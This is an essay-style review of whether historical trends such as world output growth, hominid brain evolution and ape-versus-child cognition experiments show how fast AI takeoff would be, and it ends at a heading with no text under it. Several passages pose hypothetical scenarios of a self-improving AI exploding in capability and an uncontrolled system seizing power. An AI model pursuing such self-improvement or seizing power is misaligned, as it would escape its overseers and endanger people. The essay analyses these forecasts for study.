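# Whether long-run historical trends in capability are evidence about the speed of AI takeoff

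## What takeoff speed is, and how a past trend could be evidence about it

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability, or from its first large economic effect, to something far beyond it. Estimates range from minutes to many decades. Nobody has observed a complete takeoff, so people have tried to estimate its speed from past trends in the brains and abilities of the human lineage, the output of the world economy, earlier technologies, and AI itself. Some infer from these trends that AI will leap ahead, and others that it will advance in steps that people can follow. A third group thinks the trends hold little information about AI because different processes produced them.

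Tom Davidson points out in his *Takeoff speeds report* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that a faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It also leaves less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and makes it more likely that one company or country ends up far ahead of the rest.

### The date and the speed

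When takeoff begins is a separate question, which people in the field call "timelines". Someone can expect human-level AI in 2028 followed by decades of slow change, or in 2070 followed by a week of upheaval. Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction from AI hold the first kind of view. They expect human-level AI very soon but don't expect AI to transform the physical world for a very long time.

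The arrival date of human-level AI and the speed of takeoff still affect each other. Davidson argues that, for a given difficulty of training human-level AI, a faster takeoff means a later arrival, because weaker systems do less to speed up research beforehand. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano that set the terms of much of this debate, likewise presents slow takeoff as the view on which AI has a larger effect sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, objected in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that "sooner" there means sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects at a later date. Cotra also expects slower takeoff to go with longer timelines in practice. So historical evidence that changes someone's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive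 may not change their view of takeoff speed.

### Three measures of speed

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is clock time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long a machine would take to get from human-level intelligence to radical superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. During takeoff the machine reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson, a critic of this picture, quotes Bostrom as finding a fast or moderate takeoff more likely. Clock time is hard to measure here because people disagree about what would count as human level and even more about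 what would count as superintelligence.

Christiano avoided both endpoints by defining takeoff speed in terms of world output. Takeoff is gradual (he wrote "slow") if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows at around 3% a year and doubles in about two decades, so even Christiano's gradual takeoff would involve far faster growth than any in living memory.

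In a later online exchange, where he put about 30% on fast takeoff, Christiano said he had set the threshold roughly so that fast takeoff would break any plausible quantitative precedent in history. A commenter replied that history contains precedents. Daniel Kokotajlo, for the research group AI Impacts, had taken estimates of gross world product back to prehistory and looked for every case in which output doubled over some period without having earlier doubled over a period four times as long. He found two. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, though it had never before doubled within four thousand years. It probably also met the condition between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. Christiano conceded the point, but said he was somewhat sceptical of the figures and suspected that later revisions would soften those accelerations. His doubt is reasonable, since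 Kokotajlo himself calls the earliest records sparse. But because of these cases, nobody can dismiss fast takeoff, in this sense, simply as unprecedented.

Growth in world output appears to have accelerated less sharply in the better-documented centuries. Davidson computed the ratio of each doubling time of world output to the next. The ratio was between two and three for the four doublings between 1100 and 1913, and has stayed below two for the five since. He calls a ratio of four or more fast and a ratio of two or less slow. He guessed that the AI transition would involve a couple of ratios of three or four, with better than a one-in-five chance of a ratio above eight.

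Davidson's main measure, though, is about ability rather than output. It is the time from when AI could readily take over 20% of the cognitive tasks that people do to when it could readily take over 100%, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the switch would be profitable, that organisations could make it within a year if they tried, and that there is enough computing power to replace every worker on the task. Davidson admits that nobody can currently measure this quantity in any straightforward way, and he derives it from a growth model of AI research.

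These measures can conflict. Suppose AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in a year, but regulators let it into the economy gradually over several decades. Takeoff is then fast in capabilities but gradual by Christiano's criterion. Now suppose capabilities rise over ten years while regulation keeps AI out of almost every business, until a system that its makers have failed to control seizes power. Takeoff takes ten years by Davidson's measure, but world output shows no effect until the last week. Yudkowsky expects something close to this second case, with growth staying near 5% a year until everyone dies and no four-year doubling of output before then. Bostrom's measure starts at about the point where Davidson's stops, so takeoff could last ten years by Davidson's measure and one day by Bostrom's.

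Even a gradual takeoff can look abrupt to those living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through an example in which AI can fully substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. If human output is 100, AI output goes roughly 1, 4, 11, 33, 100, 300. The total first doubles within one year in the last step, from 200 to 400. Over the four years before that, it also roughly doubled, from 101 to 200, and ordinary growth in human output takes it past a full doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as gradual, although AI went from about 1% of the economy to three quarters of it in five years.

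Some of the disagreement about AI's future comes from such choices of definition, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction. They add that people with similar training who look at the same data reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definitions.

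### What it means to generalise

A system generalises when it performs well on kinds of task unlike those that training or natural selection shaped it for. The human brain is the standard example. Yudkowsky says that selection for chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans produced a brain that could also, with knowledge added later, build a nuclear plant. He distinguishes this from covering many tasks shallowly. In 2021 he judged that MuZero, a game-playing system, beat chimpanzees across a wide variety of video games, and that GPT-3, a language model, beat them across a wide variety of text problems, but that both were less deeply general than a chimpanzee.

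Much of the worry about fast takeoff is about generalisation. People have time to see an AI coming if it has to learn jobs one after another, but not if it learns to do everything at once. But none of the long historical records measures generalisation directly.

World output is the clearest example. David Roodman, an economist who built a series of it for Open Philanthropy, explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that his figure for 10,000 BC is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Until about 1800, output grew mostly because population grew. If the number of farmers doubles and each grows as much wheat as before, wheat output doubles even if no farmer has learned a new kind of task. Capability can also exist long before output rises. If Yudkowsky is right that building reactors took no new "brainware", people already had the capacity for it during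 millennia in which output barely moved.

The abilities of a species similarly combine separate factors, because what humans can do depends both on what each brain can learn and on how much earlier generations have left for it to learn. Davidson's percentage of tasks would also rise for different reasons, either because companies trained AI on one occupation after another or because a single system picked up occupations it had not been trained on. To infer from any of these trends how AI will generalise, one needs a further premise that connects the two, and that premise needs its own support.

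### Growth that depends on size

Many of the arguments from history use one equation. Let $A$ be the size of whatever is growing (population, output, the quality of software). Its growth rate is proportional to $A$ raised to a power $B$:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = sA^{B}$$

Here $s$ is a constant that sets the pace. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind his essay, Roodman traces the use of this equation for human history to Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted it to world population in 1960. The exponent $B$ is the part that matters for takeoff. Each doubling takes $1/2^{B}$ times as long as the doubling before it, so if the first takes ten years the rest follow:

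| B | Successive doublings, in years | Time for all doublings together |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10, 20, 40, 80 | no limit |
| 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 10, 7.1, 5, 3.5 | about 34 years |
| 1 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 years |
| 2 | 10, 2.5, 0.6, 0.2 | about 13 years |

When $B$ is below zero, the percentage growth rate falls as the quantity gets bigger; at −1, the quantity grows by the same amount every year. At zero, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. Above zero, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time, so the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. Slate Star Codex's *1960* gives an example with $B$ equal to one. A world of 100 million people in AD 1, with a first doubling time of a thousand years, reaches 200 million in 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1,600 million in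 1875. The dates get closer together as they approach 2000 and never pass it. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world by that date at the latest.

On a smooth curve of this kind, the doubling just before the first one-year doubling takes $2^{B}$ years. Takeoff is fast by Christiano's criterion if that doubling takes more than four years, which requires either $B$ above two or a break in the curve. Roodman's preferred estimate of $B$ for world output since 10,000 BC is 0.55. Growth can therefore accelerate until the formula gives infinite output and still count as gradual takeoff. It may not feel gradual, since with $B$ equal to one, that point comes only eight years after the start of the four-year doubling.

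Whether a trend seems to contain a break depends partly on how it is plotted. Roodman plotted his series three ways. On ordinary axes, it looks like a hockey stick. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where exponential growth would be a straight line, it still curves upward. When he also stretched the time axis around 2047, the points fell close to a straight line, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as small ripples. A rise that looks sudden on a graph is therefore weak evidence of a break until someone specifies which curve they expected instead.

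### When a trend counts as evidence

Roodman consults history because the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that forecasters do better when they add an "outside view", the record of similar past cases, to their "inside view" of the case at hand. He does not claim that the outside view should override the inside view. The advice also does not settle which past cases are similar enough to learn from, and most of the dispute about AI is over that question.

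A past trend is evidence about takeoff speed only if it is more likely under one view of takeoff than under another, and if the process that produced it also applies to AI.

If a past trend is three times as likely on the fast view as on the gradual one, observing it should triple the odds of fast takeoff. If both views predict it equally well, it should not change the odds. For example, the steady growth of the world economy in recent decades favours neither view. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until the end, and Christiano expects it to leave the trend only once AI is already very powerful, so both predict ordinary years of 3% growth long before that point.

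Doubt about whether the same process governs AI usually makes a record weaker evidence, but not worthless. For example, a record might be 80% likely on the fast view and 20% likely on the gradual view if the same process governs AI, and 50% likely on both views if it does not. If there is a one in four chance that the same process governs AI, the record is 57.5% likely on the fast view and 42.5% likely on the gradual one. That makes it about 1.35 times as likely on the fast view, down from four times if the same process were certain to govern AI.

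Christiano applied this kind of reasoning to the human advance over other apes. He explains the advance by the fact that evolution had not previously been selecting for usefulness. Suppose this explanation has probability $p$ of being right if intelligence is a technology like any other, and that it makes a sudden advance unsurprising. Then the advance had a probability of about $p$ or more even if intelligence is not special. Its probability under any rival theory is at most one, so the advance can multiply the odds that intelligence *is* special by at most $1/p$, which is two if $p$ is a half and ten if $p$ is a tenth. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He wanted Christiano to say what curve relates investment in brains to results, and how it would look for AI, before treating smooth progress as the default. The bound is sound, but it is tight only if $p$ is high, and that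 needs its own argument.

The main positions differ over both parts of the test. Yudkowsky thinks the human case shows that a small change in design can bring very wide generalisation, and that AI developers may well find such a change before weaker systems have transformed the economy. Christiano expects gradual takeoff because developers will be optimising AI for usefulness throughout. Hanson divides economic history into a few growth modes, long periods that each had a roughly constant growth rate, and infers that output could double in days in a coming mode. Roodman fits a single accelerating curve to much the same history. The curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which he takes as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that the historical record gives less reason to expect explosive growth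 than such curves suggest. Davidson bases his estimate mainly on the inputs to AI research, such as computing power and spending. Others consider the long-run record uninformative because evolution and farming economies worked too differently from AI development for their pace to indicate how fast AI will develop.

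## The growth of hominid brains and abilities

Human evolution is the example people most often cite in support of a fast takeoff. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises the argument that ancestors no more capable than chimpanzees became, in a geologically short time, a species with language, art and science that dominates the world. Whether this was a jump depends on what is measured. Brain size grew steadily for more than two million years, but humans gained most of their current abilities after that growth had stopped.

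### Brains, tools and "modern" behaviour

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated between five and eight million years ago, according to most genetic and fossil estimates. For several million years, the brains of hominids (here, the human line since that split) stayed close to ape size. They began to grow substantially with the genus *Homo*, between two and three million years ago.

| Species | When it lived | Typical brain volume (cm³) |
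|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 390 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 2.9 million years ago | 450 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4 to 1.4 million years ago | 600 |
| *Homo erectus*, early African | 1.8 to 1.5 million years ago | 800 |
| *Homo erectus*, later Asian | within the last million years | 1,000 |
| Neanderthal | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,450 |
| *Homo sapiens* | since about 300,000 years ago | 1,350 |

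These are rounded averages, and those for the older species come from a small number of skulls. Brain volume rose by roughly 40% per million years between *Australopithecus afarensis* and early *Homo erectus*, and at about the same rate from then until *Homo sapiens*. This is steady exponential growth, with a doubling time of about two million years. Neuron counts differ by a similar factor. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a chimpanzee's has an estimated 28 billion, based on its size.

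Hominid technology barely changed for a very long time and then accelerated, with almost no further change in brain size. The oldest claimed stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, and simple flakes struck from cobbles become common after 2.6 million years ago. Shaped handaxes appear about 1.76 million years ago, and hominids kept making them for more than a million years while their brains grew by about half. Around 300,000 years ago, toolmakers in several regions were preparing a stone so that the next flake would come off in a planned shape. By 50,000 years ago people were making fine blades and bone tools, by 11,000 years ago they were farming, and by 5,000 years ago they were writing.

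Archaeologists disagree about when people began to behave in recognisably modern ways, with ornaments, symbolic marks and long-distance exchange. An older view, based heavily on European sites, placed a revolution about 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and some of its supporters credited a late genetic change in the brain. Later finds of engraved ochre and shell beads in Africa, some at least 100,000 years old, persuaded many others that these practices developed piecemeal. The dispute bears on AI because a late genetic change would be a clear case of one small change enabling many abilities at once, whereas piecemeal development would not require such a change. Mostly stone, shell and bone survive, and people almost certainly made beads before the oldest ones that have been found.

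### Returns on better cognition

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the hominid record to estimate "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much further a mind can improve by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average. In the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, that number was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Similarly, an AI's progress fizzles out if each round of self-improvement makes possible only a smaller one, and explodes if each round makes possible a larger one and the rounds are short.

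His argument that AI could be in the explosive case runs as follows:

1. Natural selection worked in essentially the same way throughout the evolution of mammals, with no basic innovation comparable to the invention of sex.
2. Hominid cognition improved at a steady or rising pace under this process. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
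3. So each improvement did not cost sharply more selection than the one before.
4. Natural selection is slow and has no foresight, so engineers should find the same improvements easier to make.
5. Hominids did not redesign their own brains. An AI that improves itself also becomes better at improving itself, and so it should climb the same curve faster and faster.

On this view, a self-improving AI either stalls because it cannot yet make useful changes to itself, or gets past that point and speeds up. Yudkowsky expects the border between the two to be narrow. He leaves open whether reaching superintelligence from there would take seconds, years, or something in between.

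Whether hominid cognition grew at a steady pace depends on how one measures it. Yudkowsky admits that anyone can pick three fossils whose spacing suits their argument. He relies instead on his general impression that brain volumes, throat shapes, preserved tools and campfires show linear or somewhat faster than linear progress. Brain volumes fit that description. Tools fit it less well because handaxes changed little for a million years, but toolmaking later accelerated, which is hard to reconcile with a process that was running out of improvements.

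Yudkowsky adds an argument from energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brings little further benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, just as someone whose room is already bright enough would use more efficient light bulbs to cut the bill. Hominid brains grew instead, so better brain algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, at least for most of the period. Yudkowsky says this argument shows the direction of the effect but almost nothing about its size.

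His argument from the lack of rivals is weaker. He reasons that if each step in cognition were far harder to evolve than the last, chimpanzees should have reached the early steps, such as a simple protolanguage, while hominids were still working on full syntax. But hominids did have close rivals. Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large as ours, survived until about 40,000 years ago. Part of today's gap between humans and the next cleverest animal exists because the species in between died out.

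### Fitness and ability

A more serious problem is that selection on brains probably intensified. Once hominids competed mainly by outthinking each other, cognition would have accounted for more of the differences in survival. If brains improved steadily while selection grew stronger, each improvement was harder to achieve than the last.

Yudkowsky answers with population genetics. If a mutation raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction $s$ in a population of $N$, then its chance $P$ of spreading to everyone and the number of generations $T$ it takes to do so are approximately

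$$P = 2s, \qquad T = \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

In a population of half a million, a mutation that gives a 3% reproductive advantage has a 6% chance of spreading, which takes about 875 generations, or about 20,000 years. If the advantage is only 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and spreading takes 8,750 generations. If improvements to the brain had become much less valuable, they would have nearly stopped. Since they continued, each successful mutation must still have brought a worthwhile advantage.

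This shows that returns in *fitness* held up, but not that returns in *ability* did. Yudkowsky grants part of this when he says that if everyone wants the slightly cleverer mate, a tiny gain in cognition can bring a large gain in offspring. The same problem arises with anything else that made intelligence more valuable, such as better tools, a richer diet or larger groups. Successive mutations could each have raised fitness by 3% while adding less and less to what a brain could do. Nobody knows how much a given improvement in thinking raised a hominid's fitness at each date, so we can't rule this out.

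The step from evolution to engineering is also less secure than it appears. Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took much longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. Animal brains are about 600 million years old, and that last step took about 1.8 million years, or 0.3% of the total. The same share of 80 years is three months. He doesn't claim that engineering would match evolution's timing this closely, only that it should not suddenly become much harder at a point where evolution did not.

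But he allows for one exception, where engineers might build an AI that matches *Homo erectus* on most tasks without resembling one. By 2021 he thought AI was developing in this way. He told Christiano that when early primates first began to think deeply, they could not write code as well as Codex, a programming model. If AI acquires abilities in a different order from animals, the short time between two stages of animal evolution is weak evidence about how long AI will take to get from one level to another.

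### Gains that can happen only once

Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but the landing relied on a very large population that had been storing up knowledge for thousands of years. Crediting more of the difference to population size and communication leaves less to credit to better brains. If culture was the main cause of the human advance, comparing humans with chimpanzees greatly overstates the returns on cognition.

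Yudkowsky himself considers the objection that the ability to accumulate knowledge may be a threshold that a lineage crosses only once, in which case AI cannot gain from crossing it again. One reply is that humans may have only just crossed it, since they pass on skills slowly through speech and cannot copy them from one head to another, as AIs might. But the first small amount of sharing could matter most. A thousand individuals who share 1% of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, while a thousand who share everything might not outdo a hundred million who share 1%. However, Yudkowsky points out that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing did, which is odd if a single threshold accounts for nearly everything.

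He finds a similar argument about generality less convincing. According to this argument, humans can grasp concepts that chimpanzees cannot, such as the number thirty-seven, so our species may have reached a level at which it can understand anything understandable. He objects that many people try and fail to learn linear algebra. A mind that could build a new way of representing each new kind of problem would be more general than any of us.

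Yudkowsky concedes that records of growth can hardly show whether a gain was a one-off. He is willing to believe that hominids crossed important thresholds, but not that such a young species has already crossed all of them. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about what minds could be like, and fossils provide little evidence for it.

### Bodies, diets and neurons

How fast brains evolved depended both on how hard they were to improve and on how much a better brain helped the animal. The researcher Carl Shulman raised this point in 2021, in the transcript *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. He was addressing a puzzle for people who think scaling up existing AI methods will be enough for human-level AI. If larger brains make animals smarter, why aren't elephants and whales smarter than humans?

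Shulman first estimates how much humans and other animals benefit from intelligence. He takes the correlation between IQ and success at work to be 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, about 0.4 in simple jobs, and about 0.2 in repetitive manual work. An animal that has no hands, or that spends its life grazing or filtering food from the sea, has even less use for intelligence. If its correlation is 0.1 or 0.05, it gets a quarter to a tenth of the benefit that a human does. The comparison is loose because success at a job is not the same as leaving descendants.

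A human-sized brain would also use a smaller share of a large animal's energy. An elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, and energy use rises with roughly the three-quarter power of body mass, so the elephant uses about 16 times as much energy. A brain that used as much energy as ours would therefore take one sixteenth of the share it takes in a person. On these figures, the energy saving is larger than the loss of benefit, so ways of life alone cannot explain why elephants didn't evolve human intelligence. Shulman goes on to look for a difference in the brains.

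He finds one in the neuron counts of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. Among rodents, brain mass rises with about the 1.6 power of the number of neurons, and among primates with about the 1.1 power. Ten times as many neurons make a rodent brain about 40 times heavier, but a primate brain about 13 times heavier. An elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a human's, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, apparently to control the trunk. The human cerebral cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's, in half the mass. Because these neurons are packed more closely, signals also take less time to cross the brain.

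On this reading, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and primate brains were already built in a way that scales well. Yudkowsky also noted in 2013 that human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, but he thought the important differences were almost certainly in the algorithms. He argued that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold were enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner. This assumes that a larger brain would have been a net benefit all along. If it was a net benefit only to an animal with free hands, a rich diet and companions to learn from, even a simple change could have taken millions of years to evolve.

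Comparisons between living people are inconclusive. Brain volume correlates at 0.3 to 0.4 with measures of cognitive function, and the genetic correlation is 0.24, so size explains only a minority of the genetic differences. Shulman suggests that harmful mutations, the length of childhood, and inherited differences in curiosity and attention might explain much of the rest. He leans towards a parallel with machine learning, where results depend on a model's size, its experience and what its training rewards, but says the explanations he has looked into are still not fully satisfying.

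If human intelligence came mainly from scaling, the crucial invention happened long before humans existed. In the same discussion, Cotra took Yudkowsky to have clarified that he placed it somewhere between the dinosaurs and some primate or bird, rather than between chimpanzees and humans. She asked why the matching invention in AI should then lie in the future, when it could just as well have been neural networks in the 1960s or backpropagation, the standard method of training them, in the 1980s. Her question weakens the case for a sudden leap in design, but ability could still rise rapidly from scale alone if computing power grows quickly enough.

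### Changing selection pressures

Christiano accepts that humans advanced suddenly but denies that AI will do so for the same reason. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo (2020) quotes Christiano's reasoning at length and calls it the changing selection pressures argument.

A chimpanzee's success depends very little on making technology, doing science or building up culture, so selection hardly favoured those skills. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at them could have gone unused for millions of years. Evolution does not select for traits that will only help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even when the group gains enormously. When circumstances changed and these skills became more useful, selection could quickly favour the simple changes that improved them.

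AI developers, by contrast, will always be trying to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects them to make easy improvements as these become available. He grants that the training of a single AI system can shift from neglecting a skill to favouring it, but says this doesn't happen to the field as a whole.

The argument gives another reason to doubt that hominid evolution shows what the returns on cognition are. Early work on a neglected problem often produces large gains even if later work does not. Fast progress just after evolution began to select for culture would therefore be compatible with steeply diminishing returns afterwards.

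The timing complicates this story. If selection began to favour culture and technology when brains started to grow, more than two million years ago, then brains grew steadily and tools changed slowly for the next two million years, with no burst of easy gains. That would support Christiano's expectation that progress is gradual once something is optimising for it. If the change came within the last 300,000 years, the advance looks much more sudden, but earlier brain growth must have had other causes.

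In 2021 Christiano compared the arrival of AI with culture overtaking genetic evolution. He expected AI to overtake human researchers at about the point where it improved AI as fast as they did, just as culture overtook genetic evolution at about the point where the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in hominid history that was. Nobody knows, but a million years of handaxes suggests that culture was slower for a very long time. The crossover may still have been abrupt on an evolutionary timescale.

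### Whether developers will overlook something comparable

Ngo tests Christiano's argument by asking whether there are simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals that would make them much better at accumulating culture, and whether humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs. He gives a 50% probability of yes to the first question and 30% to the second, but stresses that both questions are hard to define precisely. Christiano's argument requires both answers to be yes, which would have a probability of 15% if the answers were independent.

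Ngo considers why other animals lack advanced culture. He assigns 45% probability to the explanation that best supports Christiano's view, that selection didn't directly favour cultural skills. Language, for example, is useless without a listener, and listeners need some protection against lies. Altruism faces similar obstacles but evolved anyway, often starting among relatives. Ngo still keeps the probability fairly high because he can imagine breeding chimpanzees for culture and getting results within a few thousand years.

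He gives a 40% chance that culture is of little use until an animal is already clever and sociable enough. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $q$, the skill reaches an average of $1/(1-q)$ learners, including the first who gets it wrong. That is 10 learners at 90% accuracy and 20 at 95%, so a small improvement in accuracy can double the number of learners a skill reaches. He gives the remaining 15% to cultural skills being too complex to evolve without other abilities already in place. In both cases, AI could advance rapidly once it had the prerequisites, even if developers had been optimising for usefulness throughout.

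A comment on Ngo's post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, treats the answer to the first question as obvious, arguing that humans could not have evolved otherwise unless one lucky mutation changed fifty things at once. But a long series of small changes, each useful when it arose, could also have added up over a few hundred thousand generations, so the 50% is not unreasonable. With 50% as a rough value for $p$ in Christiano's bound, the human advance would at most double the odds that intelligence is special.

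The comment is right that it matters more whether developers would miss such changes. Ngo thinks they might. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised early neural networks in *Perceptrons*, the field dismissed the approach, which later succeeded. He also doubts that anyone watching chimpanzees, without having seen cultural learning, would have predicted how much cultural learning could achieve. Since developers rely on automated training and understand little of what it produces, they could easily miss an important idea. They may also train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills generalise. In that case, like evolution, they would not be selecting directly for the skills they want.

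If researchers overlook an idea for a while, growth in computing power could make its eventual effect larger. If new ideas mainly save computing power, steady growth in hardware will smooth out their effects. If they mainly make better use of it, an idea found late will be applied to far more hardware and produce a larger jump. In 2020 Ngo guessed that AI had moved from the first situation towards the second. But he also notes that economic value might rise more smoothly, because people can do whatever an AI can't yet do, while an animal has to do everything for itself.

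People have drawn two conclusions about AI from the hominid record. The first is that returns on better cognition do not diminish sharply. Even if that is true, it doesn't favour fast takeoff over gradual takeoff, because Christiano, who expects gradual takeoff, also expects AI to speed up AI research and growth to keep accelerating. The second is Yudkowsky's claim that a small change in design can bring very wide generalisation. In 2021 he argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, a modest change must be able to produce them. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his colleague Nate Soares argue that the generality of human intelligence gives us our power over other animals and that machines could surpass it.

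Such a change could plausibly happen, although accumulated culture may account for much of what looks like a gain in individual brains. But it would imply a fast takeoff only if developers found it late, after computing power and the rest of the technology had moved far ahead. If they found it early, their first general systems would be weak, and everyone would see them improve. The argument for a jump therefore depends mostly on Ngo's second question, about how thoroughly AI developers search for improvements, and the hominid record provides no evidence about that.

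## Experiments and models on culture as the cause of the human advance

Humans may have pulled so far ahead of other apes mainly because they learn from one another, so that each generation starts with what earlier ones discovered. This accumulation could explain how human abilities multiplied while brains stayed the same size. It also weakens the comparison between humans and AI, because a language model learns much of human culture in training.

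### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared two explanations of what makes human minds different. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, larger brains made humans better at every kind of thinking. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from others, communicating with them and working out what they have in mind, and children use these skills to pick up most other abilities from the people around them. If the first hypothesis is right, children who have not yet started school should beat apes on all kinds of test, and if the second is right, they should beat apes only on social tests.

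The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care centre, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days. In the physical tasks, the apes and children tracked hidden rewards, compared quantities and used a stick as a tool. In the social tasks, they followed someone's gaze, interpreted pointing and copied a solution they had just seen.

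| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks, average** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |

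The averages combine tasks with different results. Children were better at working out from a noise where a reward was hidden (85% against the chimpanzees' 61%), but chimpanzees were much better at fetching a reward with a stick (74% against 23%). Herrmann and colleagues admit that the children's lead on most of the causal tasks allows another interpretation, which is that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

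The social gap also depends heavily on one task. The social average gives equal weight to three scales, and the social learning scale consists of a single task with three trials. Without it, children would average about 69% and chimpanzees about 49%, so the gap would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. That is still large, whereas there is no gap on the physical tasks.

Herrmann and colleagues doubt that *Homo erectus* had these social skills one to two million years ago, because its brain grew during childhood more like a chimpanzee's and its groups show few signs of distinct cultures. They also mention that dogs, which were bred to live with people, do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. So selection can apparently improve social skills without improving everything else.

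### Objections and later tests

The primatologists de Waal, Boesch and colleagues argued in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008), a letter to the journal, that the set-up put apes at a disadvantage. The children sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes were alone, heard no instructions and had to learn from a human. In other experiments, chimpanzees that watched a familiar chimpanzee had learned new skills and passed them on accurately.

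Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these handicaps would lower physical and social scores alike, so they could not explain why apes fell behind only on social tasks. Only the experimenter's species could explain that, but the one study they knew of that compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference. The children were also shyer than the apes. Tomasello and Call (2008), two members of the same team, answered similar criticisms from Boesch and added that captive apes show no sign of having fewer cognitive skills than wild ones. A single direct comparison of demonstrators is weak evidence, but the critics had none showing the opposite.

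The physical tests have a different weakness in that they may be too coarse. Subjects could score by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and guessing makes different levels of skill look more alike. Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten other primate species and four species of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020). Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar result for ravens. If animals with such different brains get similar scores, the tests probably miss much of what a larger brain can do.

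The difference in age matters even more for the question of takeoff, since the chimpanzees averaged ten years old and the children two and a half. A toddler who matches a nearly grown chimpanzee may already be learning about the physical world much faster. To separate the effects of brains and culture, researchers would have to test human adults who had grown up without any culture, which nobody can do.

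Culture and general intelligence may also have evolved together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans in zoos. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild, and they were better at solving problems in the study. The researchers suggest that when a species has more chances to learn from others, selection also improves its ability to learn alone. If the same happened in humans, culture could have caused the human advance partly by improving individual brains.

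### How accurately skills are copied

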